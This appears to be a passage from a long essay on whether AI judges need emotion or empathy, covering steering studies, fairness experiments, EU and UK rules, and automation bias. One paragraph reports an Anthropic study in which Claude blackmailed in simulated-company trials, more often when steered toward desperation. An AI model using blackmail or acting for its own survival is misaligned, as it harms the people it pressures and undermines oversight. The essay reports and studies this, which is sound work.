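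*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training can make a confidently wrong model unsure when it is wrong, without making its reasoning less accurate. There is also evidence that a model's doubt can serve some of the same purposes as a juror's. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline to answer when its confidence fell below about 39%, although nobody had given it a threshold. When the researchers set one, the model adjusted but gave its own confidence too little weight. This is a crude kind of doubt, but it is an internal state that makes the model hold back.

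### Seeing the case from each side

Perspective-taking doesn't require feeling, so it should be easier for a machine than affective empathy. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on standard psychological tests of understanding other minds. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising unintended offence, but apparently because it didn't say definitely what the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, it usually chose correctly.

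Before deciding, an AI judge could therefore set out how each possible sentence would look to the mother, her child, the person she defrauded and the next defendant in her position. The students in Batson's study moved Sheri up the waiting list after imagining only her feelings. A program could consider all four people without getting tired or growing fond of the first.

A model might still represent some of the people in a case inaccurately. It learns from text, so it is probably most accurate about people who write a lot or whom others write about. A hearing can correct some of these mistakes, because the mother can say that the judge has misunderstood her. Perspective-taking also doesn't tell a judge how much each person's interests should count. A swindler understands his victims very well but gives their interests no weight. The weights have to come from the law or from training, and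 describing the child's view accurately achieves little if the judge then gives it no weight.

### What has no evident substitute

A machine can only partly replace a judge's ability to notice what matters in a case. A program can check for every feature that someone listed, and a second model can look for results that seem unjust. But a perceptive judge is useful for catching what nobody listed, and the rigid models in Katz and Zamir's experiments didn't adjust their decisions well when the result was unjust.

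The motive to keep looking seems easier to replace, because software doesn't get bored. Sánchez gave six leading models financial questions, first with only the documents that contained the answer and then with those documents mixed in with others. In the second condition, the models searched more, using their tools 1.6 to 3.2 times as often, but all six were less accurate, by 4 to 18 percentage points. Since they were already searching harder, a motive like fear probably wouldn't have helped much.

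A machine has no evident substitute for acknowledging a wrong as its own. Retraining an AI judge doesn't make it recognise what it did to a man it wrongly convicted, and Sparrow doubts that we could even make sense of its remorse. Equal standing has no technical substitute either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks citizens can keep it under an AI judge, but even if they can, better software alone wouldn't secure it.

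### Emotion-like states in language models

Research on the internal workings of language models suggests that they do more than just show emotion. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced emotional expression to particular groups of components inside models. Adjusting these components controlled the emotion in a text more accurately than asking the model for it. But these results concern the tone of a model's writing, and a judge's tone is less important than the decision.

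*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a 2026 paper by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could strengthen or weaken these representations directly, which is called steering. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of trials set in a simulated company. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the figure rose to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", without claiming that it feels them.

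The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this claims too much. They say an emotion reorganises a creature's processing. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts until the danger has passed, whereas Claude's representations only change what it is likely to write next. They also object that Claude represents each emotion consistently, while brain scans of people feeling the same emotion vary widely.

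The second objection isn't convincing. If brain scans had shown a consistent pattern for fear, nobody would have concluded that people aren't really afraid. The first objection is stronger, but it rests mainly on how these models are built rather than on measurements of what steering does to their processing. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, found something a little like narrowed attention. They had four small models imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa Gambling Task. Emotion made no significant difference on average, but in some settings models that had imagined an angry scene responded less to losses and settled on a few decks too early.

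None of this shows whether the models feel anything. To predict what a desperate character in a novel will do next, a model needs some representation of desperation, so we would expect to find one whether or not the model has experiences. Responding to steering is also too common to be a sign of feeling. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of all nine models tested, including the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that often drifts off topic and that few people would say has feelings.

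### Machines with something to lose

Sánchez points out that when a model is wrong, the person who signed off on its answer may face a court-martial or a lawsuit, but the model faces nothing. Antonio Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, and his colleague Kingson Man suggested in 2019 that engineers build robots that have something to lose. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and so on within limits, and Man and Damasio think that feelings are how a creature experiences its success or failure at this. They would make robots deliberately vulnerable, whereas engineers usually make them tougher. They would build the robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could register damage anywhere in their bodies, and give them the job of keeping themselves in good condition.

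With Hartmut Neven, they later tried a simple version in software. They built a neural network that sorted pictures of digits or clothes, and the pictures it received could raise or lower its ability to learn. Mistakes could therefore damage the network, and in that sense it had a reason to recognise the pictures correctly. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing. This is a useful result about learning, but keeping something within limits doesn't show that the network feels anything, any more than it shows that a thermostat does.

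In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to empathy. They argued that engineers who teach machines only to recognise and display emotions are building something like a sociopath. They proposed instead a vulnerable machine that understands other people's states through its own, so that harm to someone else registers as bad for the machine too.

This might work for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, but it is less clear how it would help a judge. Being able to overheat teaches a machine nothing about eight years in prison, and empathy built this way might be as partial as Bloom says human empathy is. The machine would also have an interest in its own survival, so it couldn't fairly hear a challenge to the government's spending on AI judges, for example. To meet Nussbaum's standard of the judicious spectator, it would have to filter out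 its emotions wherever its own interests were involved.

### A judge that could suffer

A machine that really feared error might decide worse because of it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered small language models choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. A calm model usually took the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. When the researchers induced fear by prompting, the model never gambled, and its reasoning showed that it was playing a role: "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". When they induced fear by steering, the model's reasoning sounded frightened, and it became more cautious but still responded to the size of the prize.

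Fear also distorted how the model treated probabilities. With the prompt, it behaved as though even a high chance of winning were small. In a judge this would be worse than a shifted threshold, because applying a threshold evenly doesn't help if the judge misreads the evidence. Other emotions may distort judgement in other ways. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that models gave emotion priority over cost when deciding whether to pay to punish an unfair division of money, and Claude blackmailed more often when researchers turned up "desperate". Ho and colleagues' mostly negative results suggest that such effects aren't inevitable. In all these experiments, researchers either induced the emotion or relied on the models' own ratings of it.

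Engineers might tune a machine's fear to the harm each error would do, but as with a human bail judge, the right decision threshold could then do the same job without the fear. If the fear were conscious, the machine would also suffer. Curry and Cercas Curry accept that we have a duty not to create sentient machines, and a court system would be a bad place to break it. Human judges choose the work, go home in the evening and can resign, whereas a court could run thousands of copies of an AI judge at once on its most distressing cases, and alter or delete them when they made mistakes. People would owe such a judge some protection, and deleting it might be a wrong that somebody had to answer for.

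A machine with only the functional state would avoid this second problem, though the state might still distort its judgement as fear does. But Gaita and Véliz think that a wrongdoer has to be able to feel what the wrong means, so only a machine that can suffer could satisfy them.

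## Do people accept decisions from a judge that feels nothing?

A judge that couldn't suffer might satisfy the people whose cases it decided, even if not Gaita or Véliz. Some of the UK judges in the focus groups doubted this, because they thought people who lose need to have been heard by another person. Psychologists have known for decades that being listened to makes people more willing to accept a loss, but they have only recently begun to test whether the listener has to be human.

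### Being heard

In 1984 the American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. People who had lost were much more willing to accept the result if they thought the procedure had been fair. They tended to see it as fair if they had been able to tell their side, if officials had been polite and had applied the rules evenly, and if they believed the officials were trying to do right by them. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice.

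People seem to find a procedure fairer when they have a say, even if it can't change the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenters had set it. These students rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say did, but less fair than those who spoke before the decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, explain that giving someone a chance to speak recognises them as a member of the community. They add that people must feel heard, which a sham hearing won't achieve.

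Most of what Tyler's interviewees wanted doesn't require a judge with feelings. The exception may be the belief that the judge means well, though a human judge can create that belief with good manners alone. An AI judge is less likely to create it, because litigants know it is an AI. The Nation predicts that robot judges will fail for this reason, arguing that they are "just computing" and can't reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to your argument.

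### The fairness gap

In September 2020 Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans a short story about a man named John Smith. In one version he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another he wants bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and in a third he wants a light sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing had a fatal heart attack. Either a human or an algorithm decides, always against John, and the story describes both as very good at the job. Some versions give John a hearing. If the algorithm is deciding, he speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions. The decision follows either a flowchart that anyone could understand or reasoning too complex to describe simply.

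Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points below the human. A hearing added about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021, the algorithm was rated 0.58 points below the human, and a hearing and understandable reasoning again added about 0.3 points each.

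An algorithm that gives John a hearing and reasons clearly is therefore rated about as highly as a human judge who does neither. This could matter in practice, since human judges decide many things without a hearing. But a hearing also raises the human judge's rating. In the second experiment, it raised the human's rating from about 4.6 to 4.9 and the algorithm's from about 4.1 to 4.3, so the gap between them didn't narrow. Still, people saw some value in a hearing before an algorithm, which The Nation's prediction would not lead us to expect.

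The experiment did not clearly show that people mind an algorithm more when it sets a prison sentence than when it examines a camera. The penalty for using an algorithm was larger for sentencing (0.56) than for bail (0.41) or the camera refund (0.35), but these differences could easily be due to chance. Only about 550 people read each story, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

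Chen and colleagues also tried to work out why people rated the algorithm lower. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy explain 29% of the gap in the bail experiment, and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Doubts about whether the algorithm understood John's perspective explain 12%, and doubts about whether John felt he had a say explain only 2%. They infer that people mostly doubt a machine's competence, in which case better machines could close the gap.

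That may be too optimistic. The percentages depend on a strong assumption that the researchers admit they can't check. They also never asked whether participants thought the judge cared about John, which is different from understanding his perspective. The four beliefs together leave almost 30% of the penalty unexplained, and a wish for a judge who cares could explain some of the rest.

### Reasons and human review

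Explaining the individual decision seems to work better than a hearing. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from authorities rejecting a request. The requests came from an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who wanted to study for a master's degree. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

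When the letter gave no reasons, or only general rules, people rated an automated decision about half a point less fair than a human one on a seven-point scale. When it gave reasons specific to the case, such as that none of the daycare centres the mother had chosen had a free place, the gap fell to about 0.2. Individual reasons improved the ratings of both kinds of decision, but improved those of automated decisions more. This is encouraging for supporters of AI judges, since a language model can write individual reasons cheaply. But being refused a daycare place is much less serious than being sent to prison or having a child taken away, and people might feel differently about automated decisions in those cases.

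Adding a human has an even larger effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap disappeared if a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even when the human's review was minimal. This held for White and conservative participants, but among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), 264 participants thought a decision less fair if they believed it came from an AI judge, but rated a human and an AI working together about as highly as a human alone.

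An earlier summary of the first of these projects, the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), reports that the perceived fairness gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Perhaps people who expect less from human judges think they have less to lose from replacing them. In all these experiments, though, participants rated decisions about somebody else. A much better test would use participants who had argued a case before a language model and lost.

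*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* describes a survey in Kenya that included explicit questions about legitimacy. The country's courts have a backlog of about half a million cases, so cheap legal research would be useful there. Each of the 2,246 people in the nationally representative sample judged four invented cases. In one, the government has banned riding a bodaboda, a bicycle or motorcycle taxi, in shopping malls to protect shoppers. Martin rides his into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court then decides whether he broke the rule, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program".

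Participants rated their agreement that the court's decision was legitimate on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.51 when a human did the research for the court and 3.49 when a program did. In the study's analysis, the data were about 25 times as likely if the source of the research made no difference as if it made one. Participants did respond to how the court applied a rule, giving an average of 3.59 when it followed the rule's purpose and 3.40 when it followed the wording. But a human court made the decision in every case, so the survey fits the experiments on human review and provides very little evidence about whether Kenyans would accept an AI judge.

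### Sympathy with a label on it

An AI judge might also try to win people over by expressing sympathy, which language models are good at, at least in writing. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared ChatGPT's replies to people's personal experiences with replies from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Readers gave ChatGPT 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers 3.47. ChatGPT's lead was 0.83 points when readers didn't know who had written each reply, and 0.38 when they did.

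Labelling a reply as AI-written can by itself lower how empathetic people find it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an earlier experiment in which an AI wrote every reply, but the experimenters attributed some of them to humans. People found the replies more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. The more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

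In Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects cancelled out, so correctly labelled replies from humans and from AI made people feel equally heard. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found a similar pattern with medical questions. People gave the highest empathy ratings to answers that a chatbot had written but that they believed came from a doctor.

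A court couldn't honestly take advantage of that last result, because it would have to tell litigants who was deciding their case. The relevant results are therefore those for correctly labelled replies, which suggest that an AI judge's sympathetic words would do about as well as a human's, or slightly better. The experiments also suggest a risk for human judges, since one who let a chatbot write the kind remarks might make a very good impression but lose it if somebody found out.

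Wenger and colleagues had participants imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then pick a reply from a pile marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the first three experiments they picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, although they rated the AI's replies higher. The difference in ratings was large when students had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points out of 7 when the researchers used better human ones. People might similarly avoid an AI judge that they would have been satisfied with. If so, surveys of whether people want an AI judge will underestimate how readily they would accept its decisions.

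These experiments were very different from a court case, however, because the replies were meant only to comfort and none told anyone that they had lost. A mother just sentenced to prison may find warm words from the judge insulting, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) also point to studies in which people found social gestures from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate.

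### Is distrust of machines a bias?

The law professor Andrew Woods argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that people's distrust of decision-making machines is a harmful bias. He thinks we should ask whether a machine does a job better than whoever does it now, not whether it has flaws. People tolerate enormous risks from other humans but almost none from machines, so one fatal crash may turn them against driverless cars. He also cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict patients' behaviour better than clinicians' intuitions do. Later reviews supported Meehl, but most clinical psychologists still prefer their own judgement.

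The story about John Smith gives Woods some support. It described the human and the algorithm as equally skilled, yet people thought the algorithm was less accurate, which is what we would expect if they were biased. But they may not have believed that the algorithm was as skilled as the human. If the New York bail algorithm really could let courts jail far fewer people without more crime, a public that rejected it out of distrust would be keeping people in jail for no benefit.

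But preferring a less accurate judge is a mistake only if accuracy is all that people should want. Someone may prefer an elected government to an unelected one they know is more competent. If Chakravarti is right that a verdict expresses people's willingness to take responsibility for punishing someone, they may likewise prefer a human jury they know is less accurate. Woods allows that patients who prefer human doctors for their warmth might be better off with them. His argument is therefore strongest when a decision depends on a checkable prediction, such as whether a defendant will come back to court, and much weaker for questions like how many years in prison a robbery deserves.

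### When the parties can choose

Arbitration can show what people choose when their own money is at stake. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summary before it drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the award.

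Letting people correct the summary is a good idea that human judges could copy. It shows both sides whether the arbitrator has understood them while they can still correct any misunderstanding. In Tyler's terms, it gives them a say and some evidence that they were heard.

Even high uptake of an AI arbitrator wouldn't show that people find it as fair as a human one. A builder with a small unpaid invoice may choose it because it is quick and cheap. The parties also know that a human will check the result, so they aren't choosing between a human and a machine. And they choose before either has lost. A better measure would be how often losers pay without challenging the decision, compared with people who lose before a human arbitrator.

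If two companies freely agree to let a system arbitrate who pays for a cracked foundation, their agreement gives the loser a reason to accept the result whether or not the system feels anything, just as it would if they had agreed to toss a coin. Most courts can't rely on such consent. A criminal defendant doesn't agree to be tried, and a child doesn't agree to a custody hearing, so those decisions need some other basis. Even in arbitration, the consent may be weak. John Smith "agreed" to arbitration by buying a camera from a shop whose terms required it, and participants rated his refund case as the least fair of the three, whoever decided it.

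### What acceptance can't settle

The senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos expects the public to come to accept AI decisions, and he may well be right. Their acceptance wouldn't prove the decisions legitimate, because people can accept a procedure for bad reasons. In one version of Henning and Langenbach's letters, the only explanation was that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". The mother couldn't learn from this why her daughter has no daycare place, but it raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with no explanation.

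*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, which measured the fairness gap, warns that designers could give people long hearings that never affect the outcome, or soothing but false explanations. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which also measured it, warns that token human review could make a bad algorithm look legitimate, and calls this danger "human-washing". If people are equally satisfied whether a human studies the case or glances at it, their satisfaction isn't evidence that anyone studied it. People can also accept an unreliable procedure, as medieval villagers seem to have accepted trial by ordeal.

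Rejection doesn't prove that a judge is illegitimate either. In 1900 many people would have refused to accept a woman as a judge, but their refusal was no evidence that women lacked anything a judge needs. Courts do have practical reasons to care about such refusals, since they can't settle disputes if people ignore their rulings. But to know whether people are right to reject a judge, we have to ask them why. Better figures could resolve the objection that an AI judge makes too many mistakes, but neither its error rate nor a poll showing how many people agree can resolve the objection that it doesn't care what happens to them.

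## Does a human judge still feel the weight when a machine recommends the answer?

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks a judge has to care about the people in a case. In the Daily Telegraph in June 2026, he wrote that AI lacks the ability "to empathise with human beings" and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also predicted that people will accept a loss less readily from a machine than from a person. He is happy for AI to help a judge work through the documents in a big fraud case, as long as the judge checks its work for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy.

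Sumption's prediction about acceptance fits the experiments on fairness, though in those experiments the problem mostly went away once a human had the final say. He also assumes that a judge who checks a machine's work will respond to the people in the case much as a judge who does the work would. Most courts and legislatures rely on the same assumption.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't ban AI from advising judges, but it classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively and override it, and they must know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. Recital 61 adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital only explains a law and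 isn't binding by itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems in courts from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Courts already using a system by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system changes significantly before that.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk tools, including those that draft judgments and those that pick out precedents and suggest how they apply to the facts. A transcription tool is not high-risk, and a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft has missed can be exempt, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that putting a person in charge doesn't change a tool's classification, though the rules for high-risk systems require human involvement.

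Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule. The word "solely" could make this right almost worthless, since a court might have someone approve each recommendation without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the test of "meaningful human involvement", but neither test specifies how much of the file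 a judge must read.

Courts' own policies put the responsibility on the judge. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales promised in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI would support judges' decisions and not replace them. Under its main rules, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), AI must not determine the outcome of a case, and a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable" for it. Morocco's judicial council issued similar rules on 30 November. According to iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*, they allow judges to use AI for research and preparation, but the council warned judges about "intellectual or technological dependence".

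In 2023, Sir Colin Birss, who issued the English statement, became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He took full personal responsibility for the text, and explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That knowledge made it easy to take responsibility for a paragraph, but doing so is much harder when the machine has processed four thousand pages that the judge hasn't read.

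### A thousand decisions to approve

In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in Sydney in August, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), then head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued that people have a right to a human judge and that machines should decide cases only with the parties' free and fully informed consent. Vos is an enthusiast for AI. He said lawyers and judges have no choice but to embrace it, and he expects machines to decide some kinds of case. Courts might start with questions that are largely calculation, such as damages for a personal injury. He noted that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention.

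The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he admits some people disagree. He says that even if they are correct, the right to a human decision is so deeply entrenched in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases that only legislation could change it. He leaves open whether everyone should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

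In an earlier speech, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, Vos gave a different reason for caution, one that doesn't involve feeling. He said that courts are the last resort, so if a decision is still wrong after an appeal, usually nobody can do anything about it. But this is equally true of a human judge's mistakes.

Consent may also be a weak safeguard. Vos predicts, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, that agreeing to a machine will "rapidly become routine" because machines are faster and cheaper. In the earlier speech, his example was a choice between an AI decision in a couple of minutes and a court decision in perhaps two years. An injured builder who can't work has little choice. A government could get nearly everyone to consent by letting court delays grow.

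Vos finds it most difficult to draw the line between decisions a machine makes and decisions it assists. He observed that AI will produce its assistance much faster than judges can check it. If a judge faces 1,000 decisions, he said, economic and time pressures "will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations".

Suppose a judge has a 40-hour week to review a machine's drafts in 1,000 cases, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she needs 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks. If the machine is right 98% of the time, checking everything properly would uncover 20 mistakes, one for every 25 hours of reading. Each mistake may be a disaster for somebody, but a judge who has just read 40 correct drafts in a row will find it hard to feel any dread when she opens the next one.

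Outside the courts, Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. They had little time, and the error some feared was disagreeing with the software, because their superiors might question the change.

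### Judges who ignored the score

Judges have more independence than clerks, and in studies they often didn't follow risk scores. Since the early 2000s, Virginia has given judges risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, with the aim of keeping the least dangerous quarter of them out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that low scores led to shorter sentences and high scores to longer ones. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

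One reason was that judges kept being lenient to young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame. This is good evidence that a human in charge can preserve something the machine leaves out, since a prediction tool cannot account for reduced blame. It is weaker evidence of feeling, because a judge could apply the same principle about youth without being moved by anyone.

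Judges' freedom to depart from a risk score helped young people in Virginia but made things worse for Black defendants in Kentucky. A 2011 Kentucky law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. If the score was low or moderate, they were supposed to release the defendant without requiring money, unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new rule more closely, so not all of it came from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently.

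When judges override a risk tool, their decisions may usually be no better. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues in which only about 10% of judges did better than the tool. Most of the others overrode it no more accurately than chance. The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the tool lacked, and less likely to overreact to a shocking recent event. So a few judges seem to notice what matters in a case, but they aren't obviously the ones who feel the weight of the decision most.

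These studies from Virginia and Kentucky are evidence against the idea that judges will approve whatever a computer gives them. But we may learn little from them about how judges will treat AI-assisted drafts of whole judgments. A risk score addresses one question and leaves the judge to work out the sentence, while a drafted judgment answers every question and supplies the reasons. Singapore's courts are already experimenting with AI-assisted first drafts, according to The Standard.

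### Does advice make people feel less responsible?

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be hurt. In some rounds, either an aggressive or a cautious AI system advised them. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either kind of adviser, and the advice affected their decisions in the morally difficult cases. However, an indirect measure of how much control they felt rose in those cases. A simulated battlefield also differs greatly from a courtroom, where the defendant is real and nobody gives the judge orders.

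In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky judges' decisions in cases that came with a recommendation to be lenient and cases that didn't. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%, separately from any effect of the score's information about risk. She attributes this to the recommendation having protected judges from blame. If a released defendant hurt someone, the judge could say she had followed the official advice.

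The judges probably lost fear for themselves, which is the kind that distorts decisions, even though this looks like a loss to anyone who wants judges to feel the full weight of a decision. Suppose a wrongful release is four times as bad for the bail judge as a wrongful detention, so she jails anyone with more than a 20% risk. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame she expects until the two mistakes are equally bad for her, her threshold rises to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. She now releases the defendant with a 40% risk, which is the right decision under the public's weighting of the two mistakes.

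The same thing can work in reverse when the machine recommends detention. If the judge releases the man anyway and he commits a crime, the newspapers will report that she ignored a warning. If that makes a wrongful release nine times as bad for her as a wrongful detention, her threshold for jailing him falls to a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, risk of crime. She will jail him at any risk above that, even if she is sure that the machine has overlooked something. A court that introduces recommendations should therefore expect judges to become less afraid to release some people and more afraid to release others.

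Advice can also change what people think about. In 2021 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and home loans. In the bail cases, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain. A judge who sees a precise figure for a mother's risk of reoffending, but none for how her absence would affect her child, may think less about the child than if there had been no figures.

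Judges may also ask for advice when they are most uneasy. The American appeals judge Kevin Newsom wrote in 2024 that he had spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on whether an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping under an insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't settle it, so he consulted chatbots and said so in his opinion. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases like this, where it may be more likely to fail. If so, a court could find that its judges used AI in only a few cases and still have lost their own deliberation in the cases that most needed it.

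### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a largely automated system fails, its human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human protects the technology.

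One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot switched off and handed control to the pilots. They mishandled the plane and it stalled. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes, but she points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to do it without warning in an emergency.

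A judge with 1,000 drafts resembles the pilots in some ways. If one of the 20 bad decisions sends an innocent man to prison, her name will be on it, and under the policy she will be fully accountable. The officials who gave her 2.4 minutes for each case and the company that supplied the system can say that a human made the decision. She can't tell the man why the court disbelieved him, because she never considered whether to believe him.

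Unlike the pilots, the judge has complete authority and could refuse to sign until she has read the file. Judges are also better protected than most people from legal action over their mistakes, so she mainly faces public blame and perhaps her own guilt. But her authority isn't much use if refusing to sign means that 900 people wait another year. She may feel the weight of every case and still be unable to do anything except work faster, and then her distress would help the man in prison no more than indifference would.

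The threat of blame can help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but it won't help one who has too much to read. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid missed an event, students using the aid noticed it 59% of the time, while students without one noticed 97% of the same events. In a second experiment, published the next year, students who had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer mistakes of this kind. These students, unlike an overloaded reviewer, had time to look at the other instruments.

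### Deciding before looking

The simplest remedy is for the judge to reach a decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this by asking 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose for themselves first, and others had to wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These groups followed fewer bad recommendations than people who saw the answer and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a court that lets judges pick the software they like may end up with a design that prevents fewer errors.

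Deciding first has a cost, however. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays to read with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They had become more independent without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. This fits Tetlock's view that people tend to defend an answer once they have committed themselves to it. (The radiologists who answered first took no longer over the task, which is encouraging.)

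Some judges have already used an even worse version of deciding first. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then asked a language model to write the justification. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, so its errors were easy to miss. Judges are most likely to discover that a decision doesn't work when they write out the reasons, and these judges had left that to the model.

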